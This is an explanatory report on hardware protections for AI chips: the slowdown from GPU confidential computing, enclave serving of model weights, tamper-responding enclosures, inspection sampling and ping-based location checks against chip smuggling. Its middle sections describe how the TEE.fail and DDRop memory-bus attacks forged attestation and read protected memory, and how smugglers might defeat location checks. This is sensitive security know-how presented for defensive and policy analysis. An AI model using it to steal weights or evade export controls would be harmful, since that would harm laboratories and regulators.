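The newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to a full rack. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. When Nvidia announced the system at the CES trade show in 2026, VentureBeat called it the first platform to offer this protection across a whole rack. Nvidia says the chips are in full production. So far, most of these descriptions come from Nvidia itself, and the chip Gu and colleagues examined is two generations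 older.

### What encryption costs in speed

Confidential computing slows a GPU's communication with the CPU and other GPUs but barely affects its arithmetic, so the overall slowdown depends on how often the GPU has to communicate.

Asad and Grunseid measured the effect of confidential computing on one server with eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload with it on and with it off, using the same disks, GPUs and copy of the model. They restarted the machine between runs because an early test without restarts had shown a 16 per cent loss on a workload that loses 2 per cent. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology.

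With well-configured software, inference throughput (tokens produced per second) fell by under 1 per cent on one GPU, about 1.5 per cent on four and about 3 per cent on eight. With badly configured software, it fell by 30 to 40 per cent.

Most of that difference comes from how the software sends commands. Each command to a B200 took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. A common serving program, vLLM, sends about 185 commands for each step of its output, so a step that normally took 4.5 milliseconds took 2.3 milliseconds longer in confidential mode. Engineers can avoid much of this delay by recording a sequence of commands and sending it as one. In a synthetic test, recording the whole step cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

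Reading back the results causes another delay. Normally the CPU copies each new token in the background while the GPU starts on the next. In confidential mode the copying holds up the scheduling program, so the GPU sits idle. An unmodified version of another serving program, SGLang, lost 34 to 39 per cent of its throughput this way. Moving the copying to a separate thread solved most of the problem.

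The figure of "under 1 per cent" somewhat understates the loss. It comes from a model nine times the size of the one that lost 34 to 39 per cent, and larger models lose less anyway. It also applies to only one combination of prompt and answer lengths. Across ten such combinations, the median loss was 1.2 per cent and the worst was 6.5 per cent. On eight GPUs, answers of only 256 tokens raised the loss to about 14 per cent.

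Software also made a large difference in tests on eight B300s and eight H200s by Verma and Drean, who work for Tinfoil, a company that sells confidential inference. With unmodified vLLM, the delay between tokens rose by about 30 per cent under heavy load and more than doubled when the server handled one request at a time. An engine adapted to confidential computing cut the increase to about 1 per cent in the best case. On a single H200, they measured an 8 per cent loss of throughput for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model for which *EnclaveX* reports losses of 35 to 63 per cent on the same type of GPU.

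Nvidia advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance with confidential computing. Its published results for a large model on B300s show throughput losses of 1 to 7.5 per cent, and only two of the fourteen settings reached 98 per cent. The laboratory's customers would probably accept even a 7.5 per cent loss. The laboratory would have to rent about 30 more GPUs to make up a 3 per cent loss on 1,000, but about 540 more to make up a 35 per cent loss. A law requiring confidential computing before operators had updated their software would therefore cost them far more than the best benchmarks suggest.

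Confidential mode also switches off the GPU's performance counters because they could reveal what a program is doing. Engineers rely on those counters to find out why a program is slow. Nvidia offers a separate development mode in which the counters still work.

### The bill for a 10,000-GPU cluster

Training loses more performance than inference in these tests. Asad and Grunseid put the loss at 10 to 13 per cent for eight GPUs. If training throughput fell by that much, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need about 1,110 to 1,490 more to maintain its output (10,000 / 0.90 = 11,111 and 10,000 / 0.87 = 11,494).

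But their percentages for training measure extra time, not lost throughput. One training step of a model with 41 billion parameters took 13.95 seconds without confidential computing and 15.8 seconds with it. That is 13 per cent more time but only 11.7 per cent less output, and the cluster would need about 1,330 more GPUs to make up the loss. A step of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, went from 2.16 to 2.40 seconds, and the cluster would need about 1,110 more. The correct range for these two runs is 1,110 to 1,330 additional GPUs.

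Verma and Drean found larger losses when they fine-tuned a model (trained a finished model further). The loss was largest with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. LoRA requires less arithmetic from the GPUs per step, so the fixed delays take up a larger share of the time.

| Training run on eight GPUs | Throughput lost | Extra GPUs needed by a 10,000-GPU cluster |
|---|---|---|
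| Mixture-of-experts model, B200 (Asad and Grunseid) | 10.0% | 1,110 |
| 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers, B200 (Asad and Grunseid) | 11.7% | 1,330 |
| Same model, 8-bit numbers, B200 (Asad and Grunseid) | 19.4% | 2,410 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning, B300 (Verma and Drean) | 21.0% | 2,660 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA fine-tuning, B300 (Verma and Drean) | 29.7% | 4,220 |

The 8-bit run matters less than it seems to, because on that system the model trained more slowly in 8-bit even without confidential computing.

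The two teams also disagree about the cause. Asad and Grunseid attribute all of the lost training performance to encrypted traffic between GPUs. But Verma and Drean's H200s, which don't encrypt that traffic, still lost 18 per cent of their performance in full fine-tuning. Verma and Drean found a fixed delay of roughly 10 microseconds for each exchange between GPUs on both generations, and suspect that Nvidia's firmware causes it. If they are right, faster encryption alone won't remove the slowdown.

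These runs all used a single server, whereas 10,000 GPUs fill 1,250 servers that have to exchange data over a network. Normally a network card can read and write GPU memory directly. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks this, so data has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to that server's GPU. In their tests, the encrypted path between CPU and GPU carried only about 10 gigabytes per second, against more than 50 without encryption. They didn't measure traffic between servers, which could add a great deal of overhead, so 1,110 extra GPUs is better read as a minimum for a cluster of today's Blackwell servers.

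Newer hardware may lower the figure. A Vera Rubin rack keeps the traffic among its 72 GPUs inside one protected system, although 10,000 GPUs would still fill about 139 racks. The TDISP standard would let the GPU and the network card join the CPU's enclave directly, with encryption in hardware and no bounce buffer. The white paper lists it as an option for Blackwell, but in June 2026 both benchmark teams still described it as a future feature.

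### Serving a model without exposing weights or prompts

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a laboratory could use these parts to serve its model from somebody else's data centre. The laboratory first encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage. It keeps the decryption key in a key management system, a service that releases or uses keys only under set conditions.

The operator then starts a small loading program inside an enclave. The program contains no secrets, since anyone with the file could extract them, and it can communicate with the outside only through one channel to the host. It creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its attestation report. The key management system checks the report, encrypts the weights' decryption key with that public key, and sends it back through the host. Only the enclave can decrypt the reply. The program then uses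 the key inside to decrypt the weights and loads the model.

A customer's software can check the same kind of report and encrypt a prompt so that only the enclave can read it. The answer comes back encrypted too. In a simpler version, the cloud provider decrypts the prompts and passes them to the enclave. This still protects the weights, but the provider can read the prompts.

Security depends heavily on where the key management system runs. The cloud provider's own service is the most convenient, but a thief who takes over the laboratory's cloud administrator account could change the access rules and decrypt the weights. Running the system on the laboratory's own machines avoids that danger, but the laboratory then has to secure the connection and check attestation reports correctly itself. The system can also run inside the enclave so that the key never leaves, as RAND's SL4 and SL5 require.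 This is harder to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage.

The laboratory and its customers must also trust the loading program, which handles both the weights and the prompts unencrypted. If the laboratory builds it alone, customers can't rule out a hidden function that copies their prompts. If the operator builds it, the laboratory can't be sure that its weights are safe from copying. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want everyone involved to be able to read the source code. They also suggest a build process that always produces an identical file, so that each party can build the program and check that it matches the published version.

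Parts of this are already in use. Tinfoil runs all its models in enclaves, and Nvidia offers a reference design in which a key broker releases the model's key only into protected memory. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names eleven cloud providers, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave, that are adopting Nvidia's confidential computing.

The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic does not cover the connections between accelerators. A laboratory whose model needs eight GPUs therefore has to choose hardware that encrypts those connections. The many Hopper servers still in service do not, so a laboratory using them would have to trust the operator not to tap the connections.

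## Protecting a chip from someone who can touch it

Attestation and encryption protect the laboratory's weights as long as nobody tampers with the machines. But the 1,000 rented GPUs are in the operator's building, where a technician can open a server any working day. Engineers can build a device to reveal tampering, obstruct it or react to it, and the right choice depends on what the protection is for.

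### Evidence, resistance and response

A tamper-evident device shows traces after someone has opened it. The simplest example is a seal that tears, which doesn't stop anyone and helps only if someone inspects it. A tamper-resistant device is hard to open, for instance because the manufacturer has embedded the circuits in hard resin. A tamper-responding device detects the intrusion and reacts, usually by erasing its keys and sometimes by making itself unusable.

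Evidence of tampering is enough for periodic checks. If inspectors visit a data centre every few months to confirm that the chips still keep honest records, the owner knows they will find any broken seal. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that this deters only a covert adversary, which wants to cheat unnoticed. An overt adversary doesn't mind being noticed. For example, a state that has decided to leave an agreement can send the inspectors home and open every device the same week. If a limit on a chip's use has to survive that, the device must disable itself before the owner can reach the part that enforces the limit.

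Evidence of tampering also isn't enough to protect the laboratory's weights, because a thief might already have copied them by the time the laboratory finds a broken seal on a server. The laboratory needs a device that either resists attack for longer than the attacker can keep trying or erases its keys before the attacker can reach them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a self-disabling chip as, in effect, a tamper-evident chip with built-in enforcement. It rates the feasibility as medium and estimates that development would take one to five years. Some versions would require new chips, but engineers could retrofit others to existing chips, given temporary access.

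### What TEE.fail obtained

Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that a hobbyist could monitor the traffic between a processor and its memory for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. They disclosed the attack in October 2025 and presented it at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Earlier research had put the cost at around $170,000, and companies that rely on enclaves have often argued that physical attacks need a specialised laboratory and expensive equipment. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which a data centre's operator already has.

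The researchers obtained a key that certifies the attestation reports of an Intel server processor that was fully up to date and had Intel's highest trust rating. With that key they could sign a valid report for a machine that had no protection. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at the highest level, and the attack takes about 15 minutes. On AMD's Zen 5 server processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine, despite a recent AMD feature that hides the virtual machine's encrypted memory from the host.

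Both makers encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text. Intel (2026) explains in a technical paper that this keeps data secret only from someone who sees the encrypted memory once. Someone who monitors a running server sees it many times and can learn from what repeats. The design therefore assumed that nobody would watch the memory while it was in use. Intel's earlier enclaves for PCs used a stronger method, but it covered only 512 megabytes of memory. Servers needed up to a terabyte, so Intel gave up some of the protection to cover that much.

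The attack compromised Nvidia's confidential computing without breaking the GPU, because Nvidia relies on the CPU's report to show that the confidential virtual machine is genuine. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* quotes the researchers calling such virtual machines "the trust anchor" of Nvidia's scheme. They passed Nvidia's attestation with a forged CPU report and a borrowed GPU report, while running their workloads with no enclave. A laboratory that accepted those reports would have sent its decryption key to a machine whose memory the operator could read.

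Some of the same researchers had published a related attack called WireTap a few weeks earlier, and a separate team had published another, Battering RAM. Both worked only on servers with older DDR4 memory, but TEE.fail works on DDR5, which current servers use.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack that interferes with the data passing between processor and memory, which TEE.fail only reads. The attack uses a device with $159 worth of parts that someone can install in minutes. It exploits the lack of a guarantee that the researchers call freshness. The processor can't tell whether its encrypted memory is current, and old data still decrypts correctly. On Intel's processors in their default mode, the researchers read a victim's protected memory and then restored it, so that the victim's attestation status stayed the same. The Hacker News' *New DDRop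 Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that this is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date Intel system of this kind, rather than only read data from it.

### The makers' reply

Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail the day it was disclosed. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement, repeated that such physical attacks were out of scope for its products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said AMD planned no mitigations, for the same reason. Intel (2025) had declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for the two earlier attacks because it had stated the limits of its memory encryption in 2021.

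Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." The makers can fairly reply that they disclose the limits in their technical documents. A table in Intel's 2026 paper, published five months before DDRop, rates its memory protection against physical attackers as "Partial" for secrecy and "No" for the replay of old data. But cloud customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the cloud provider, which has physical access to the machines. The laboratory needs the protection Schneier describes, even though Intel and AMD never promised it.

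No complete fix exists for the processors already in service. Intel has indicated that it can't change their memory encryption through a microcode update, which is how it repairs many other flaws. Some recent Xeon processors have an optional mode that stores a check value with each line of memory to detect many kinds of alteration. Intel recommended this mode as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The check values take up space otherwise used for error correction, so the server becomes somewhat less reliable.

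DDRop partly defeats the stronger mode. The attacker can no longer switch off the protection of someone else's virtual machine, but can still start a malicious one and forge the measurement that identifies its software. For the laboratory that may be just as bad, since its key management system would accept the malicious machine as the approved one and send it the key to the weights. A lasting repair would need new processors with stronger memory encryption, and Chuang and colleagues write that more research is needed to make such encryption work with as much memory as a server has.

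Meanwhile, users have fallen back on the security of the building that houses the chip. Some services now release secrets only to specific CPUs that they know to be in a secure place. Intel has also published a scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data centre operator signs a statement that it controls a given processor. *Physical integrity* describes the guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control at a Google data centre, and argues that an outsider has little chance of getting an attack device in. It is much less reassuring about insiders and about governments that can compel the operator to cooperate. An operator's signature is therefore useful to a laboratory that trusts Google's guards, but not to a regulator who suspects the operator.

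### What banks and governments already use

Hardware security modules have had stronger physical protection for decades. They are small computers that store keys and carry out cryptographic operations for banks, certificate authorities and governments. A typical module erases its keys when it detects an intrusion.

Petrie and Aarne describe the methods. The manufacturer can wrap the circuits in a fine conductive mesh and have the device continually measure the mesh's electrical properties. A drill or probe that breaks a conductor changes the measurement. Other sensors can detect radiation, laser light, abnormal voltage, and temperatures that are extreme or changing too fast. A battery keeps the sensors running when someone unplugs the device. Because an attacker will target the weakest sensor, several sensors should each be able to trigger the erasure independently.

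In April 2025, four devices on sale from IBM and Private Machines held the highest certification for such equipment. Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of any of them, though an attack had succeeded against an older IBM model. That record is hard to interpret because the makers disclose little about their defences, so few outsiders can test them, and a state that had broken one would have no reason to announce it. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they can't estimate the cost per device.

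The cost per device matters most to an attacker who needs to open many of them. If opening one accelerator without triggering the response cost $100,000, opening 10,000 of them for a secret training run would cost $1 billion, the entire budget RAND assigned to a top-priority state operation. A thief who wants a model's weights, however, may need to open only one server.

Some of this protection is now moving into chips. In November 2026 AMD introduced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips for defence, critical infrastructure, data-centre networking and finance. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) reports that AMD bonds a second piece of silicon full of sensors to the back of the main one, and that the chip won't start if anyone has damaged or removed this sensor layer. Versal chips are reconfigurable chips for embedded systems and are very different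 from data-centre GPUs. The sensor layer also guards the silicon itself, whereas TEE.fail and DDRop target the connection between a processor and its memory modules. An accelerator is less exposed to these attacks because its memory sits inside the same package, but today's confidential GPUs still depend on a CPU whose memory sits outside its package.

### A sealed box for accelerators

The most detailed plan for giving AI chips this kind of protection is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version in which the manufacturer puts each accelerator, all its memory, and a smaller chip called the guarantee processor in a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor observes what the accelerator does and can sign statements about it, such as that a training run stayed below a certain size. It can also enforce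 rules, which only an agreed group of parties may change.

The enclosure is meant to stop the owner from bypassing the guarantee processor or stealing its signing key. If someone tampers with it, both chips erase their secrets. The owner could then still use the accelerator for ordinary computing but could no longer produce valid statements about it, which is enough for verification. For enforcement, the designers offer an optional response that destroys the accelerator.

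Petrie and Aarne list three ways to disable a chip. Capacitors could send a damaging voltage surge through it, and engineers could add them to existing designs. Large numbers of one-time switches spread through the silicon could change state permanently and leave the chip inoperable, but designers would have to plan for them from the start. The most experimental idea is a reactive material on the chip's surface that would burn out critical parts.

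An enclosure could also work without a battery if its walls contained a mesh that acts as a physically unclonable function and generates a key. Cutting the wall would change the mesh and so destroy the key. But generating the key can take seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds. Losing a key also disables the accelerator only if the key decrypts something the accelerator needs to run, such as its firmware. One disloyal employee at the manufacturer could leak that firmware and make every opened device usable again.

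The size of the enclosure determines how much encryption the system needs. If the enclosure surrounds a single chip, everything that leaves the chip has to be encrypted. Hopper GPUs can't encrypt the traffic between them, so an enclosure for them would have to hold all eight GPUs of a server and the switches that connect them. The CPU would have to be inside too if the GPUs still relied on its enclave.

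### Heat, repairs and false alarms

A hardware security module does little computing and gives off little heat, so its maker can seal it completely. But a single Nvidia B200 can give off 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, so its enclosure has to let the heat out without leaving an opening for a probe.

The barrier can go between the chip and its cooler, where it has to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well, or it can enclose the cooler too. An air-cooled enclosure needs holes, and Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with metal foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path inside. Radio sensors could check that the foam keeps its shape. With liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through a similar barrier, or the liquid inside could circulate in a closed loop and transfer its heat at the enclosure wall. Newer racks such as Nvidia's NVL72 pack chips so densely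 that they need liquid cooling, so a rule that assumed air cooling would already be out of date.

Repair may be the harder problem, because for security an enclosure should never be reopened. Large enclosures are quicker to design, since they can follow the standard dimensions of a server tray or rack and don't have to fit closely around a particular chip. But they contain more parts that can fail. If one accelerator in twenty fails each year, a sealed server with eight has about a one-in-three chance of a failure in its first year, and a sealed rack of 72 is almost certain to have one. After five years, about 16 of the 72 would have failed.

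The operator could install spare accelerators inside the enclosure, just as solid-state drives include spare memory. At that failure rate, keeping 72 accelerators in service for five years would take about 21 spares. Petrie and Aarne expect this to work better in racks like the NVL72, where the chips communicate through central switches, than in Google's TPU grids, where a dead chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

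Fans and power supplies, which fail often, can stay outside the enclosure, where technicians can replace them. The CPU's memory modules also need replacing from time to time, but they have to go inside, because TEE.fail and DDRop both exploit access to them. When a module failed, the operator would have to either take the sealed server out of service or have a trusted repair shop open the enclosure, replace the module, and seal and certify the device again. The repair shop would then be a target for anyone who wanted to tamper with the machines.

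False alarms do more damage when the response is stronger. A cooling failure might set off a temperature sensor, or a battery might run flat in a warehouse. If each enclosure held one accelerator and wrongly triggered once in a thousand years on average, a fleet of 100,000 would have 100 false alarms a year. If the response only erases keys, the operator could have the device checked and get new keys, but if it burns out the chip, the operator has lost an expensive accelerator and may suspect that somebody triggered the response on purpose. The cautious choice for a first mandate is therefore to erase keys and report the event, and leave self-destruction for agreements that must survive an overt break.

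Time is another obstacle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that makers would need one to four years to build the features into all leading accelerator designs. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Retrofitting would be faster, but an added part is easier to detach and needs its own secure supply chain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly concludes that chip-based verification in general would offer the most insight into how a country uses its chips, but that it has unsolved technical problems and might require replacing insecure chips.

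### How many seals to inspect

Tamper-evident enclosures avoid many of these difficulties, since they probably need neither a battery nor a way to destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from the monitoring of nuclear material. Someone would have to fit the seals in advance, because an ordinary server may show no sign of tampering afterwards. KU Leuven (2025), where some of the researchers behind the Battering RAM attack are based, warned that maintenance staff or a government could use it without leaving a trace.

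Inspectors can check a random sample of devices instead of every one. Suppose a country has 100,000 sealed accelerators and has secretly opened 1 per cent of them. Each randomly chosen device has a 99 per cent chance of being intact, so the chance that all 300 devices in a sample are intact is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 per cent. Checking 300 therefore gives inspectors about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one opened device. If the country has opened only 0.1 per cent, they need to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

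| Devices opened, out of 100,000 | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 300 |
| 100 | about 3,000 |
| 10 | about 26,000 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

Random checks are therefore good at catching large-scale cheating. A secret training run at the frontier would need thousands of accelerators, and a few days of inspection would probably expose it. Random checks are nearly useless against the theft of weights, because a thief may need to open only one server, and a sample of 300 would include a particular device only 0.3 per cent of the time.

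All these figures assume that inspectors always recognise tampering when they see it. If they recognised it only half the time, checking 300 devices would detect tampering with 78 per cent probability instead of 95, and they would need to check about 600 to get back to 95. If the country could open a seal and restore it perfectly, no sample would be large enough. Petrie and Aarne mention that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but defeating the seals on a large share of a data centre's machines unnoticed would be difficult, and harder still if each device had several different seals.

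The inspectors also have to choose the devices themselves and be sure they get the ones they chose. Otherwise, an operator with a few hundred untouched accelerators could present the same ones repeatedly under different labels. A printed serial number is easy to copy, so each device should prove its identity with a cryptographic key inside the enclosure.

False alarms would also cause trouble. If wear or rough handling made 1 per cent of intact devices look opened, a sample of 300 from an honest country would include about three that looked opened. The inspectors would need an agreed way to examine those devices more closely, perhaps in a laboratory that both sides trust, before they accused anyone of cheating.

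## Checking where a chip is and whether its use is authorised

A location check mainly serves a government that wants to know whether an exported chip has stayed where it was allowed to go, whereas enclaves and tamper sensors can serve the chip's owner or a laboratory that rents it. The location check is also the chip feature closest to becoming law. A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require it for advanced chips sold abroad.

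Smuggling is the main reason to check where AI chips are. The United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China since 2022, but most are made outside the United States, and a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), a discussion with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's research centre CSET, cites an estimate that over 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The true number could be very different, because prosecutors and journalists have exposed only a little over ten schemes and researchers have to model the rest.

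Inspectors can count the servers in a data centre, but a determined smuggler can deceive them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. The alleged scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A dummy server would fail a test that requires the chip to produce a cryptographic signature.

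### What a delay proves

In ping-based location verification, a trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number to sign and return, as a verifier does in attestation, and times the reply. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay puts an upper limit on that chip's distance from the server.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the landmark sent the challenge, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the rule as D = 200 × T, where T is the one-way time in milliseconds and D is the greatest possible distance in kilometres. Each extra millisecond of round-trip time adds 100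 km to that distance.

The chip can't sign a number it hasn't received, so its owner can easily delay the answer but can't send it early. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is near, while a slow one proves very little. A smuggler can't beat this check by relaying the challenge to a distant chip, as they can with some attestation checks, because the round trip adds to the delay.

Radio and satellite signals can travel faster than signals in fibre, at up to 300,000 km per second, the speed of light in a vacuum. IAPS points out that a verifier who calculates with this speed gets a maximum distance that the chip cannot exceed. The same 10-millisecond reply then places the chip within 1,500 km.

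Avellar and Grunewald nevertheless warn that smugglers could reduce their delays with "dark fibre", spare cable that carries no public traffic. This works against a verifier who estimates distance from normal internet delays, which include congestion and detours. Suppose ordinary traffic in a region takes 10 milliseconds to travel to a machine 600 km away and back. A chip 900 km away on a direct private line could answer in 9 milliseconds and appear to be closer than 600 km. Such estimates give investigators useful leads, but a rule that treats a pass as proof of location should use the physical limit set by the speed of light.

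### Borders, detours and missing landmarks

The closer the landmark is to the place the regulator wants to rule out, the faster the reply must be. The distances below for Seoul and Gdansk come from IAPS, and Kuala Lumpur is an easier case.

| Landmark | Place to rule out | Distance | Longest round trip at fibre speed | Longest round trip at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | Hainan, China | about 1,900 km | 19 ms | 12.7 ms |
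| Seoul | Qingdao, China | about 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Gdansk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | about 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |

The last row leaves almost no time for anything except the journey, and the chip also needs time to sign.

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In an example from IAPS, data travelling from Moscow to New York goes through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km. The delay measured at a landmark in New York would show only that the machine was within 11,050 km. If the calculation assumed that the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the radius would grow to nearly 16,600 km, which covers most of the world.

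Many chips that are where they should be would therefore fail the location check. After some experiments with real internet delays, IAPS thought this might happen in more than half of cases under the stricter vacuum limit. The regulator would then need a closer landmark or another kind of check, and couldn't count the failure as evidence of smuggling.

A sparse network makes this worse, because a chip 1,500 km from the nearest landmark can't prove that it is any closer. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide, and adds that a network aimed at the riskiest countries could be smaller. IAPS expected a basic system to cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate more, up to $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5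 million a year for the landmarks, but even that is small for a company of Nvidia's size.

A regulator can also look for changes in a chip's response times. If a chip has answered one landmark in 8 milliseconds for a year and suddenly takes 40, someone may have moved it. But the data centre may only have changed its network provider, so an official would have to ask why the time changed.

### Silent chips and stolen keys

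The easiest way to evade a ping is not to answer it. A chip in a crate or a warehouse can't reply, so the check can't detect diversion until the chip should have been installed and online. A smuggler can also keep a chip off the public internet permanently. The regulator will notice missing replies only if it has a registry of which chips exist and where each one belongs.

A chip may also stop responding because it has broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which had to replace about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, a country with 100,000 registered chips would lose about 450 a year. A smuggler might hide a few dozen missing chips among these failures, but 20,000 would be obvious.

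A more capable smuggler could extract the chip's private key and install it on an ordinary computer in the approved country. The computer would answer every challenge on time while the chip worked in China. James Petrie, a compute security specialist quoted by AI Frontiers, says Nvidia's key is very difficult to remove. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each GPU by the physical quirks of its hardware, which are harder to copy than a key. The prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests. Among 100,000 chips, one mistake per thousand would produce 100 false results.

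An attacker could also take over a landmark and falsify its measurements. IAPS accepts that capable attackers can defeat delay-based checks, but argues that the checks would still discourage most smugglers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* adds that a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This is a good argument about commercial-scale smuggling, but it is much weaker against a state, which could work out how to extract keys once and then repeat the method, although each chip would still need physical work.

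### Pings against inspections

In October 2026 CSET published *Tracking AI Chips*, a study by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. It compared five categories of method on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which includes GPS and pinging. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspection and pinging met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security.

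GPS can be accurate to a few metres, but data-centre walls often block its signals, and IAPS cites researchers who faked them with about $200 of equipment. Methods that infer a chip's location from the networks around it are also easy to fool. Video has become less reliable now that software can generate a convincing live picture of a data centre, though an inspector can make faking harder by asking staff to do something unexpected.

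Mail-in inspection is more debatable. Avellar and Grunewald rate it as highly effective. In their version, an official picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver the matching chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. The deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country. But the owner could send a different chip with a false serial number, which supports CSET's doubts about security. An embassy could catch the substitution by powering up the chip and checking its signature, but few embassies have the equipment or the trained staff.

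CSET compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than pinging. CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine pinging with a small number of physical inspections. It recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, at first accept any method that meets the four criteria.

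A result that holds in 10 million scenarios is robust to changes in the model's inputs, but it can't show how many chips a real system would catch, because nobody has good data on how smugglers would respond. Feldgoise acknowledges that pinging has "serious limitations that reduce its usefulness", and says the amount of smuggling it would deter is unknowable. CSET expects pinging to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but not to stop it. BIS staff would still have to follow up each lead, and Avellar and Grunewald describe the agency as short of money and dependent on outdated technology.

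### Whether it can be done

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the idea in technical discussions by saying "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

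Foster wants the bill to pass, and the association represents companies that would have to comply with it, so neither is neutral. The public evidence favours Foster's view that a basic version can work. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary prototype already runs on H100s and that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing location software based on communication delays. The association has a better case when it calls the method "untested", because a working prototype doesn't show that the method works against smugglers trying to defeat it.

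Part of the disagreement arises because the same term covers location checks in software and those built into hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the software version as possible in the near term, but says that hardware versions with strong tamper resistance still need research. Estimates differ even for the software version. Avellar and Grunewald include it among measures that could start within about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated two to four years in 2025.

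Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argued that tracking wasn't feasible at scale and that users could route pings through proxies with relative ease. The argument about proxies is mistaken, because a proxy adds delay and so can only make a chip look further away. But Hoefer also objected that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or a middleman with ties to China. Better measurement wouldn't answer this objection, because a Chinese company can rent computing power abroad without moving any chips.

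### Nvidia's own location software

While Congress debated the bill, Nvidia built its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. The optional software lets customers monitor their GPUs across several data centres. It estimates where the GPUs are from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

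On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the software for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators) outside the United States. Customers can use it to prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the company will continue to check customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free.

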